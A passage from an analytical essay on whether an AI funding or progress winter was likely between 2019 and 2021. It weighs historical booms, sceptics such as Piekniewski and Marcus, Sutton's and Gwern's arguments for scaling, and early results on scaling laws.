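Counting only boom years makes more sense if the boom of the 2010s resembled the earlier ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, thought it did. His 2016 essay *This AI boom will also bust* starts with an analogy about pipes. An invention that made every pipe cheaper could be worth as much as the world spends on pipes. An invention that improved only the largest pipes would allow dramatic demonstrations but save much less money, because most of the value of pipes is in small ones.

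Hanson compared deep learning to an improvement to the largest pipes, because it did best with plentiful data and needed scarce specialists, while companies got most of their value from simple predictions on small datasets. He quoted a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI really need linear regression, a basic statistical method, on cleaned-up data. He had also heard that most attempts to use deep learning for such predictions produced less than older methods would have.

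Hanson argued that if deep learning were about to remake the economy, companies should already be having astonishing success with it in many areas. He was responding to claims such as a 2013 estimate that computers put 47 percent of American jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. He considered driverless cars a plausible exception. But even if they replaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be a historically ordinary rate of automation. It would take another ten job losses of that size in the same period to clearly exceed that rate. He concluded that the boom would soon bust to the extent that it depended on such grand hopes.

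He extended the comparison in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. He listed booms of interest in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s, and said that in each one people relied mainly on impressive demonstrations as evidence. He then considered whether AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, stood out more than the best results of earlier decades had in their time. He thought it was an unusually large jump but in line with the jumps of the previous 70 years. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo ahead of trend by date but on trend after adjusting for computing power.

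Earlier demonstrations had misled people. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT completed SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English. It could work out what pronouns referred to and answer questions about its own actions. AI students spent decades reading a dialogue with SHRDLU, according to Haigh's 2024 column in Communications of the ACM. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even within its world of blocks.

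By early 2019, language models had better evidence behind them than SHRDLU had. SHRDLU's dialogue didn't show how often the program failed, but BERT's GLUE score came from questions that Google hadn't chosen, and OpenAI had measured GPT-2 at four sizes on the same tests. This is a good reply to the complaint that each AI boom rests on demonstrations. It supports the claim that models would keep improving more than the claim that funding would continue, because a high GLUE score doesn't bring in revenue.

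Pretraining was also a possible answer to the pipes argument. In 2016 a business with 2,000 labelled examples usually had little use for deep learning, but by 2019 it might only have to fine-tune a model that a large laboratory had pretrained. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *this ai boom will also bust* had asked whether deep learning would bust or give way to more general systems that needed less supervision and data. GPT and BERT were a step in that direction. However, GPT had done badly where labelled examples were few, so it was still mostly a hope that pretraining would help small users. Another reader reported spending a summer mainly on getting good training data for neural networks, and said that the previous method would have worked just as well with such data, and faster.

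Hanson's interviewers raised a different objection, that growth in computing power might drive progress. He replied that computers had passed cockroaches in raw computing power long ago, and mice more recently, but that no machine could do everything either animal does. He allowed that someone who believed existing learning methods needed only more data and larger models would see it differently, but he pointed to many problems those methods didn't solve. Whether more data and larger models are enough is the central disagreement about language models. Past booms can't resolve it, because nobody in the 1970s or 1980s had a system whose general language ability improved predictably with size.

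Hanson's claim was also broader than this forecast. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That can be true while language models improve quickly for three years, and Google can keep funding research that improves search or translation without expecting to automate half of all jobs. His list of booms reflects public excitement more than funding, since it includes the 1990s, when use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books was falling steeply. In 2016 he said only that the bust would come "soon", and his closest thing to a short-term test was a question about DeepMind's staffing late in 2019. His comparison is a reason to give some weight to the boom-year estimates, but it is little help in judging whether a collapse would come before 2022.

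### Three old weaknesses in 2019

Haigh gives three reasons why AI depended so heavily on the mood of government agencies in its early decades. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, and they needed large, expensive computers. Perhaps most important, the field produced little with clear commercial potential, so it couldn't attract a broader range of sponsors. Researchers had to keep persuading rich funders that spectacular success was close. Haigh doesn't apply these reasons to 2019, but a forecaster can check whether each one still held then.

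AI as a whole no longer depended largely on a few laboratories, but progress in language models still did. Universities in many countries taught and studied deep learning, and no single office controlled most of the money the way ARPA reportedly had in the 1960s. Google also released BERT's code and trained models, so other researchers could adapt it without repeating the expensive initial training. But the leading language models came from two companies, Google and OpenAI. If both had lost interest, others could have kept using the published methods, but few had the staff and computers to train much larger models soon afterwards.

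The machines had changed too. A university department could afford or rent eight graphics processors, which had been enough to train the bigger transformer in 2017. Lisp machines had lost to general-purpose workstations partly because, as Senator notes, workstation makers had many more customers. By contrast, deep learning in 2019 ran on chips that also had a huge market in video games, so a fall in AI sales alone was unlikely to stop the supply of better chips. However, GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT, released only eight months earlier. If progress needed increases like that, being able to afford last year's methods would not keep anyone at the frontier, and researchers would again depend on rich sponsors.

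The lack of products was the weakness that had changed most. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* describes deep learning in Amazon's Alexa and Google Home, and the technique also sorted photographs and chose advertisements. Companies had reasons to keep paying for this work even if more ambitious plans failed. But the article also reports scientists' worry that driverless cars, which companies had promised would arrive soon, might set off another winter. A well-publicised failure could have frightened investors away from other parts of AI, as people in 1984 feared a failed military vehicle would.

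Senator gives two reasons why having a product was not enough in the 1980s, and both bear on 2019. First, expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. A good program for medical diagnosis, for example, saved doctors little time because they spend little of their day on diagnosis. Second, companies that sold empty rule engines left customers with the largest cost, collecting and writing down the specialist knowledge. A pretrained language model already contains a great deal of general knowledge about language, which is an advantage over an empty engine. In early 2019, however, GPT-2 was a research result with no customers, and it was unclear which part of anyone's job it could do.

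By 2026 the three weaknesses had changed in different ways. Products are no longer missing. Senator cites a figure of 78 percent of organisations using AI for at least one function, though he also cites a study in which 95 percent of companies' generative-AI pilots were failing. The machines have become far more expensive, and the cost of the largest models has drawn researchers out of universities and into a small number of companies. AI in general has therefore become more concentrated, like language-model research in 2019.

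### Whether company money makes collapses milder

In *Another AI Winter?* (December 2019), the investor Peter McCluskey expected the move of AI research from universities to companies to make booms and busts shorter than before and keep activity closer to its long-term trend. He reasoned that companies get feedback faster than academics and respond to it somewhat more wisely.

Shorter cycles make a bust more likely to begin in any three-year window, but a shallow bust is less likely to halve investment, and a short one is less likely to keep it down for a second year. As an invented example, suppose busts came twice as often as in the two-winter history, but only one in three was deep and long enough to count as a winter. The chance of a bust in three years would rise from 9 to 17 percent, while the chance of a winter would fall to about 6 percent.

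Commercial adoption did not prevent a slump after the expert-system boom of the 1980s. During the boom, AI moved beyond the laboratory into start-ups and large companies for the first time, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM. IBM, General Electric and General Motors were among the companies that built systems for their own use. Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump, and none of the four best-known specialist firms that Senator lists exists today.

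Still, the 1980s are an imperfect test of company funding, because the boom also relied on a lot of public money. Feedback was also slow, since customers took a year or two to discover the cost of maintenance. An internet company in 2019 could show two versions of an advertising system to different users and find out within weeks which earned more. McCluskey's argument depends on this kind of feedback, which probably did make a sudden loss of faith in existing products less likely. But GPT-2 earned nothing, so there was no such feedback for it. Companies were paying for larger language models because they expected future uses, as their predecessors had done with expert systems.

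Concentrated funding creates a separate risk. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the money and each independently had a 10 percent chance of abandoning AI within three years, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least two would leave, taking at least half the money with them. With twenty equal companies, the chance of losing half the money would be close to zero. But if all the companies reacted to the same event, the chance would be 10 percent in either case, so having more sponsors helps only if they have different reasons for paying.

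In 2019 the large sponsors shared some reasons to cut AI research. Google and Facebook both depended on advertising revenue, which falls in a recession, and nearly everyone had bet on deep learning. But AI research was a small expense for companies of that size, so they could keep funding it through a bad year if they wanted to, while a start-up that depended on its next round of investment could not. A recession would therefore probably have closed many small AI companies before the big laboratories lost their researchers, and investment statistics might have shown a collapse while work on language models continued.

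The worry about shared exposure has since grown. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) notes that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund both warned in autumn 2025 that an AI bubble might burst. By then Nvidia's share price had risen sixteenfold in three years. Those warnings are poor evidence about the risk in 2019 because they concern a much larger boom. Corporate AI investment was more than $252 billion in 2024, by Senator's account, compared with about $1 billion in 1985.

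### Whether deep learning would fail like its predecessors

Patient sponsors also leave eventually if an approach stops working. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, argue that the leading methods before each winter had run into mathematical limits as well as commercial ones. They distinguish three kinds:

- The system cannot represent the right answer, whatever its settings.
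- The right settings exist, but finding them takes too much computation.
- Learning reliably would take an unrealistic number of examples.

They say an approach is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits apply at once under realistic data and computing budgets. They don't claim that the mathematics alone caused the winters.

The standard example of a limit on what a network can represent is the perceptron, an early neural network that, in its simplest form, adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. One perceptron can't learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is present. To do so, its total would have to stay below the threshold with no inputs and rise above it with either input alone. Both inputs together would then push the total higher still, so the perceptron would switch on when it should stay off. Adding a second layer of units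 removes this limit.

The other two limits are harder to use in a forecast. Training even a tiny network with two hidden units is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Classical learning theory also gives no useful guarantee for a network that is very flexible relative to its number of training examples. On a loose reading, both limits applied to the large networks that were setting records in 2019. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress that the training result concerns the worst case and that practical cases can be much easier, so a forecaster in 2019 couldn't have used the theorems to judge whether deep learning was near its end.

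The effect of making a system bigger was more informative. The search programs Lighthill criticized could look only a few steps further ahead on a computer a thousand times faster, and expert systems needed more staff as they gained rules. GPT-2's scores rose with each increase in size while the basic design stayed the same, and nobody had to write its knowledge by hand. This difference justifies a lower probability of a technical stall than the history alone would suggest, though four model sizes could not show how far the improvement would continue.

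GPT-2 still resembled expert systems in one way. Expert systems lacked common sense and gave unreliable answers near the edge of what their rules covered. GPT-2 was trained on far more text than any knowledge engineer could write down, but it also made common-sense mistakes.

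## Experts' arguments about an approaching downturn, 2018 to 2020

Most people who argued publicly about a downturn between 2018 and 2020 relied on current signs, such as test scores, car accidents and the behaviour of famous researchers, rather than on how often AI had collapsed before. They also meant different things by a winter. AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, hosted a conversation among seven experts that March, in which Oskar von Stryk of the Technical University of Darmstadt offered three meanings: overheated expectations cool down, funding falls, or progress stops. Much of the sceptics' evidence was about expectations, so it did not by itself show that funding would fall or that language models would stop improving.

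### Whether more compute had stopped helping

Filip Piekniewski's widely read post *AI winter is well on its way* (28 May 2018) gave three signs of a coming collapse: image-recognition networks had stopped gaining from extra compute, driverless cars were failing in public, and leading researchers had lost some of their enthusiasm. Piekniewski worked on computer vision and was promoting his own alternative to the usual deep learning designs.

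Piekniewski's argument about compute started from an OpenAI graph of how much compute well-known systems had used. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters. Piekniewski thought later networks got most of the available improvement from about ten times AlexNet's compute, and that little was left to gain at a hundred times. He added that engineers had to adjust the design to get better results, and that extra compute helped little without about ten times more data. He thought only simulated games could supply that much in practice.

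He was probably right that scores on ImageNet, the standard image test, had flattened. But he also wrote that AlexNet had essentially solved ImageNet, and a nearly solved test can't measure how much better a new network is. He also asked whether a model with 1,000 times more parameters was 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times, but progress doesn't require capability to grow that fast. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining errors. A thousandfold increase would then leave 51 percent of them. That is a small gain for so much compute, but the model would keep improving steadily as long as someone paid for the next increase.

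The argument fails for language because its premise about data doesn't hold there. Predicting the next word needs no labelled text, and within nine months of the post, OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages. The post mentioned only one language application, machine translation, which Piekniewski wrote had arguably improved and took all the compute companies could give it. His evidence of saturation came from images, and a forecaster had little reason to extend it to language models.

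### Driverless cars

The evidence on driverless cars was much stronger. Nvidia had promoted the idea that a single network could learn to drive directly from camera images. According to reports filed in California for 2017, its test car couldn't go ten miles without a human taking over. Tesla's Autopilot had been involved in fatal crashes, and in May 2018 it still couldn't recognise a traffic light. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after failing for several seconds to identify what was in front of it.

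Piekniewski's follow-up, *AI winter* (2018), added more cases five months later. A source at General Motors had told Reuters that nothing was on schedule at Cruise, the company's driverless-car unit, and a large-scale launch in 2019 looked highly unlikely. Tesla had postponed a promised drive across the United States without human help and had stopped offering "full self-driving" as an option on new cars. Waymo, the leader in the field, was having trouble with left turns and merging onto freeways. These cases are good evidence because the companies had announced dates themselves, and anyone could check whether they met them.

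In *Deep Learning*, a critique published in January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote that the whole field of AI could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding if driverless cars proved unsafe, or never became fully autonomous after so many promises. Such a downturn would be very close to this forecast's definition of an AI winter. His argument holds only if investors who lost money on cars would also give up on other uses of deep learning.

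Self-driving cars were a poor technical guide to language models, though, because driving requires far more reliability. A driving system that makes 100 decisions a mile and gets 999 out of 1,000 right would make a mistake about every ten miles, which is far too often. A translation program that got 999 out of 1,000 words right would be excellent.

In the AIhub conversation, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University offered another explanation, which he had heard from a colleague in industry. When Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers already had 20 years of experience with speech signals and could add the new method to existing software. Companies that then turned to driverless cars had neither the experience nor the software, so a useful result would take much longer. On this account, slow progress on cars did not mean that deep learning was exhausted. But the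 colleague worried that corporate funding might run out before the cars worked.

Others in the conversation disagreed about how far a failure would spread. Michael Littman of Brown University had become less worried about a winter because he thought AI's large-scale use protected it against the worst outcomes. Steve Hanson of Rutgers University also called himself an optimist, but he expected some of the many applications of deep learning to fail by chance and make other work look suspect. Both could be right, because wide use makes a visible failure more likely but also gives companies reasons to keep paying for whatever works. Driverless cars were the period's most serious warning sign for the funding claim.

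### The mood among researchers

The evidence for a cooler mood was mostly weak. Piekniewski counted how often Andrew Ng, a prominent promoter of deep learning, posted on Twitter:

| Year | Ng's tweets per day |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.413 |
| 2014 | 0.605 |
| 2015 | 0.320 |
| 2016 | 0.802 |
| 2017 | 0.668 |
| 2018, to 24 May | 0.263 |

The 2018 figure comes from about 38 tweets by Ng. He also tweeted little in 2015, then tweeted the most in 2016. Five months after making the count, Piekniewski himself reported that Ng was busy with a group of start-ups. That could explain why he tweeted less, and it gives little reason to think he had lost faith.

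Piekniewski inferred from two other, equally ambiguous signs that Google and Facebook were losing interest. Yann LeCun had moved from running Facebook's AI research to a post as its chief AI scientist, and well-known researchers had been meeting government officials in Canada and France. Piekniewski admitted that nobody had said the companies were losing interest and that he was reading body language. The researchers might have met officials because governments had more money to offer.

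A 2018 remark by François Chollet, who wrote a popular deep learning library, deserves more weight because he knew the field well and had no obvious reason to talk it down. He wrote that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest he had seen in five years. In December 2017 he had said that vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017, and Marcus opened his critique with that comment. But Chollet's 2018 remark was an impression of deep learning as a whole, and the follow-up post quoted it within weeks of Google's release of BERT.

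Piekniewski also dismissed evidence against him too readily. In 2018, tickets for NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, sold out within minutes. He replied that this didn't contradict his view, because hype lags behind reality. That may be true, but slow ticket sales would surely have counted in his favour, so the rapid sell-out should weaken his case at least a little.

He was more careful about when a winter would come, comparing it to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. He added that it would come "perhaps sooner rather than later". A forecaster who accepted the base rate could agree with most of this. At two winters in 63 years, the chance of another is only 9 percent over three years but passes 95 percent after about 94 years.

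### Pattern learning and common sense

Marcus's argument was more careful and applied directly to language. He argued that a deep network learns from examples to map inputs to outputs. It does well on new cases that lie between those it has seen but badly on cases outside them, and language and everyday reasoning constantly produce cases outside any training set. He concluded that deep learning might be "approaching a wall" and would not reach general intelligence on its own, though he wanted to keep it as one tool among several.

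His clearest illustration came from experiments he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary, from input to output, and showed them only even numbers. A person would have guessed the rule at once, but the networks could copy only some of the even numbers they hadn't seen and none of the odd ones, and making them larger didn't help. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network returned 14, or 1110. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so nothing in training had taught the network to switch on its last output.

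Marcus argued that the networks of 2017 had the same weakness. In one study, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about short passages. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent. For example, a system that read about a Super Bowl won by John Elway could answer incorrectly because of an invented sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in a different championship. In another case, a program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly higher or lower on the screen.

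He also listed questions that need common sense but no special training, such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. He also invented a word, "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say whether they have a schmister, but deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a definition.

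The strength of this argument depends largely on how varied the training examples are. The copying networks failed on a digit that never changed in training. Such blind spots are far fewer in 40 gigabytes of web text, which covers many kinds of people, objects and arguments. Many questions that would be far outside a small network's training data fall between examples in a large language model's. Unfamiliar cases will always remain, so this doesn't refute the argument, but adding varied data can for a long time keep extending the range of cases a model handles.

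Marcus had discussed a proposal by LeCun and others to train networks on video by having them predict the next frame, which would remove the need for labels. GPT does much the same with words. Marcus thought the approach useful, but expected such systems to still need a lot of data and to keep the weaknesses he had described.

### From a limit to a stall

Even if Marcus was right that pattern learning alone can never reach human-like reasoning, that limit would have stalled language models by the end of 2021 only if they were already close to it in 2019, the usual tests measured the missing ability, and nobody found a way around the limit in time. To use invented figures, someone who thought the limit was 70 percent likely to be real, and that a real limit had a 30 percent chance of stopping progress before 2022, should have put the risk of a stall from this cause at 21 percent.

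Results from early 2019 suggested that language models could still improve. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored more than 30 points below people, and larger versions of it scored higher. Even if networks of this kind could never close a third of that gap, the score could have risen by another 20 points.

If a system can score 75 percent, as in the question-answering study, through shallow cues that stop working when a sentence is added, then scores can keep rising while understanding barely improves. The claim of rapid progress would then hold by this forecast's tests, and the critique would also be right. The two conflict only if "rapid progress" means progress towards general intelligence, which the forecast doesn't require.

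Marcus's largest fear, nearly the opposite of a stall, was that the field would keep working on a class of limited models because they produced easy results, and would neglect riskier ideas that might lead further. Tsimenidis (2020) repeated this concern in December 2020 in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a sympathetic discussion of the critique, warning that researchers were pursuing more and more applications and letting short-term benefits get in the way of long-term science. But a three-year forecast is about short-term benefits, and a field can set records every year even if its approach won't lead to general intelligence.

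The limit could have mattered more for funding. Marcus wrote that executives investing heavily in AI might be disappointed, especially by how poorly machines understood language. He gave the example of M, a general-purpose assistant that Facebook launched with great publicity in August 2015 and later cut back to a few simple tasks such as calendar entries. Chatbots in general had also fallen short of their promise. A forecaster could reasonably have expected progress on language tests but commercial disappointment in language products, at least for a year or two.

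### The "AI autumn" and the end of an era

By January 2020 a milder form of scepticism was common. The BBC article *Researchers* quoted about a dozen people in the field on whether an AI winter was near. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield University, liked the term "AI autumn", as did several others. Verena Rieser, who worked on conversational AI at Heriot-Watt University, described "a general feeling of plateau". Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research sensed a move to a new phase. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, said that certain companies with an interest in hype had oversold AI's abilities in the 2010s.

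Edward Grefenstette of Facebook came closest to a technical argument about scale. He told the BBC that larger datasets and more compute had produced impressive advances, but that this approach would not suit every problem and that more complex behaviour would require systems that learned from less data. Others were more hopeful. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of research, said that the field was only scratching the surface. Neil Lawrence, who had just left Amazon for a professorship at Cambridge funded by DeepMind, thought that AI was still in its "wonder years". Some researchers thought it wrong to speak of a winter while companies were investing billions.

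Most of these remarks are about expectations. In the middle of the decade, people had talked about machines as intelligent as humans, and by its end they took the idea less seriously. This counts as a winter only in the loose sense. None of the researchers the BBC quoted gave a probability or a date, and they were selected by a journalist rather than surveyed. Rieser's comment is the most relevant, since language was her own subject. But OpenAI had published GPT-2's rising scores eleven months earlier, so her feeling of a plateau must have had another source, perhaps how badly chatbots still held a conversation. OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months after the article.

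For *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Karen Hao and her colleagues counted the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large open archive up to 18 November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" had become rarer by the early 2000s, while "data" and "network" had become more common. Neural networks took over from rival methods of machine learning after 2012. Mentions of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, rose quickly in the last few years of the data.

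Hao suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end because a different technique had dominated each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, expected the pattern to continue in the 2020s.

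The word counts alone don't support this forecast. The archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, so the first half of the pattern comes from general history instead, and the counts showed neural networks becoming more prominent. If we accept the pattern, the formula we used for winters turns one change of technique every ten years into a 26 percent chance of a change in any three-year period. If deep learning's ten years began in 2012, they would have ended in 2022, just after the forecast window.

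A field can also keep improving when its techniques change. The change of 2012 greatly improved image recognition, and the transformer had just replaced recurrent networks in language with similar gains. Transformers and recurrent networks are both neural networks, so counting that term would not reveal the switch. The three trends that Hao reported did not include the pretraining of language models, although GPT and BERT had appeared before her cut-off date. Popular words in abstracts reflect what many researchers are doing, and in 2018 only a few laboratories were training large language models.

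### The optimists' case from cheaper computing

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known statement on the other side, appeared a month after GPT-2. Its author, Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI history that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their programs, which always helps at first but later stops helping and even gets in the way. In his account, the breakthrough then comes from a general method that can use more compute, because compute keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as compute grows.

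His first example was chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded the same way 20 years later, but also learned through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods with little built-in knowledge of words or the vocal tract won a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers had replaced hand-designed edge and shape detectors with deep networks.

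The chess case is a counterexample to Lighthill's 1973 argument that search was hopeless because each extra step multiplies the possibilities. His arithmetic was right, but search still won at chess 24 years later because computers kept getting faster and researchers found ways to use them. Sutton's claim was about long periods like this one. He made no forecast for 2021 and acknowledged that hand-built knowledge helps in the short run, so someone could accept his whole essay and still expect a downturn from 2019 to 2021.

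Cheaper hardware alone would also have contributed little to the growth of language models from 2019 to 2021. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 2.8 times as much compute after three years, whereas OpenAI had made GPT-2 more than ten times the size of GPT in eight months. Most of the growth would have to come from larger budgets, and some sceptics thought training was already becoming unaffordable.

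Sutton chose his cases after seeing how they ended, as historians of AI winters do. His cases do not include driverless cars, where plenty of compute had not yet produced success. His computer vision example also fits the opposing view, since he noted that modern vision networks still build in convolution, a design that lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. Marcus considered convolution a rare and successful case of putting prior knowledge into a network. The dispute was partly about how much built-in structure is too much. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019).

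Henry Kautz's lecture *The Third AI Summer* (2020), given to the main American AI society that February, described three periods of AI optimism. The first AI summer rested on optimism about general problem solving, and the second on knowledge engineering, the method behind expert systems. Advances in machine learning had brought the third, and Kautz thought the stakes were now "incalculably higher". Steve Hanson made a similar comparison in the AIhub conversation, saying that researchers in the 1980s lacked data, used ridiculously small neural networks, and often worked on problems that were more like hobbies.

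These differences weaken the analogy with expert systems, whose growth depended on people writing more rules. However, the promoters of expert systems also believed they had found what the previous generation was missing. The claim that this AI summer rests on better methods is persuasive only with evidence that those methods can produce further progress, and for language models that evidence had to come from building larger ones.

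### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen used GPT-3 to defend a stronger view than Sutton's, that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning rules applied to varied experience on a very large scale. On this view, abilities that seem to need special designs will appear without them as compute grows.

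Gwern explained why this might happen. Early in training, a network does well by memorising pieces of text and picking up superficial cues, because these are the quickest to learn. For example, it could memorise the answers to a few thousand sums that often occur on the web. But there are a million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000, and ten billion for numbers below 100,000, so a network that tried to memorise them all would run out of space. The method of adding digit by digit takes the same space to store however long the numbers are, so with enough varied examples, learning the method is the way to predict the text that takes the least space.

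This is an answer to the copying experiment, in which the networks learned a shortcut because it fitted every training example. If the data are varied enough, no shortcut fits all of them, and only something close to the real rule does. A network could come to generalise this way, but training won't necessarily find the rule, and ordinary text isn't necessarily varied enough for every kind of reasoning.

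Gwern's main evidence was that GPT-3 could pick up tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling anagrams from instructions or a few examples in its input, with no further training. Marcus had argued in 2018 that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. OpenAI had not designed one for GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. The essay also addressed the apparent saturation in images, citing networks trained on much larger image collections that coped better with new tasks and altered pictures.

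In early 2019 nobody could have known that language models would keep improving. Even Gwern, a committed believer in scale, had doubts until he saw GPT-3 in May 2020. Results from several large models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made him think that the gains were shrinking, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. Instead, the improvement continued at about the rate OpenAI had forecast. Since this surprised even him, the evidence in February 2019 would not have supported a confident forecast of rapid progress.

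Gwern also noticed that the standard benchmark scores, including LAMBADA, barely reflected how much better GPT-3 was at jokes, poems and short programs. He had selected many of the samples that impressed him, so they are weaker evidence than a test. But benchmarks can evidently miss improvements as well as exaggerate them.

### How the claims turned out

The sceptics were right about driverless cars. In May 2022, after the forecast window had closed, Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, still expected no major progress on them in the next two years, although he was optimistic about almost everything else in deep learning. He wrote that cars couldn't carry the computers that the largest models need, and that driving still demanded extreme reliability. Yet the wider backlash that Marcus thought possible hadn't happened. Google and Facebook were investing heavily in chips for training,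 and several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3.

The claim that extra scale would bring no further gains proved wrong for language between 2019 and 2021. Many researchers were slow to accept this. Gwern recalled that when the GPT-3 paper appeared, the consensus was that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of compute on moderately better scores. Within half a year, the paper had won an award and people were saying the result had been obvious all along. Hao's suggestion that a new technique would soon replace deep learning also proved wrong. By 2022, large general models had replaced specialised ones in several areas of research, but the new models were still neural networks.

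In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini looked back over his talks from about 2018 to 2021 and found that he had wrongly treated language models as fun toys with no practical use. He had thought that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and that it would never form an internal model of the world, so it would remain a simple statistical predictor. GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't change his mind, and neither did PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022.

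Carlini's account is useful because he had seen all the evidence and was still wrong about what the improvements would lead to. A forecast based on test scores would have been more accurate than his judgement. He concluded that people who believe in a fundamental limit should name in advance a specific result that would prove them wrong. Marcus had come close to doing this with his examples of the invented word and the polyester shirt, but most people who spoke of a wall or a plateau had not.

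In 2025, Carlini thought that models might match human experts at most intellectual work within five years, or might level off. He cited the American space programme as a warning. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1 percent in 1958 to about 4 percent in 1965. By around 1970, while NASA was still landing people on the Moon, that share had halved, and it never recovered. A programme can therefore lose its funding at the height of its technical success, and the argument for scaling did not rule out a similar cut for AI between 2019 and 2021.

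Experts still disagree about whether pattern learning can produce reliable reasoning. Carlini listed several supposed limits that systems had partly overcome by March 2025. One model solved puzzles from fewer than four examples, and models that wrote out intermediate steps could solve problems that once seemed to need more computation than a single answer allows. Some of these gains came from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt hard problems and train it on the attempts that gave right answers. Someone who agreed with Marcus could say that predicting text was not enough and that developers had to add something else, as he had argued in 2018. A supporter of scaling could reply that developers had added more learning and compute to the same kind of network.

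## Experiments and benchmark results on larger language models

Before 2019, a group at the Chinese company Baidu had begun measuring whether language models improve as they get larger.

### Error and training data before 2019

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they shuffled a large training set, took subsets of it, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that learned best from each subset. They scored all the models for a task on the same held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

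With very little data, a model could do no better than guess. Beyond that point, the error in all four areas followed a power law:

$$\varepsilon(m)=\alpha\,m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, $\alpha$ is a constant for the problem, and $\beta$ is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage.

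| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Language modelling improved most slowly as data increased. Learning theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1, at which halving the error would take four times or twice the data, respectively. A sceptic could have concluded that language models needed an absurd amount of text, but plain text is nearly free, and the curve for language was one of the most regular the group measured.

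Better designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as data grew. The exponent relating error to data was almost the same for two different kinds of recurrent network. Changing the training algorithm for models that predict single characters cut their error by about 5 percent, as much as 70 percent more data would have. This suggests that a new idea lowers error as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, so a laboratory without new ideas can get the same gain by collecting more text.

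The curves can't continue forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Hestness and colleagues had not reached that limit on any of their real tasks. Their word models started to do worse than the power law at about 10 percent of the full dataset, but adjusting the training settings closed much of the gap. So a curve may seem to flatten only because larger models need different settings.

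In February 2019 a forecaster could have compared these results with those for GPT-2's four sizes. GPT-2's perplexities on Wikipedia articles, converted to losses, also lie close to a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about −0.09. Two laboratories using different designs had thus found similar behaviour. But GPT-2's sizes covered only a 13-fold range, and GPT-3 would be more than 100 times larger than the largest GPT-2 model.

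### The scaling laws of January 2020

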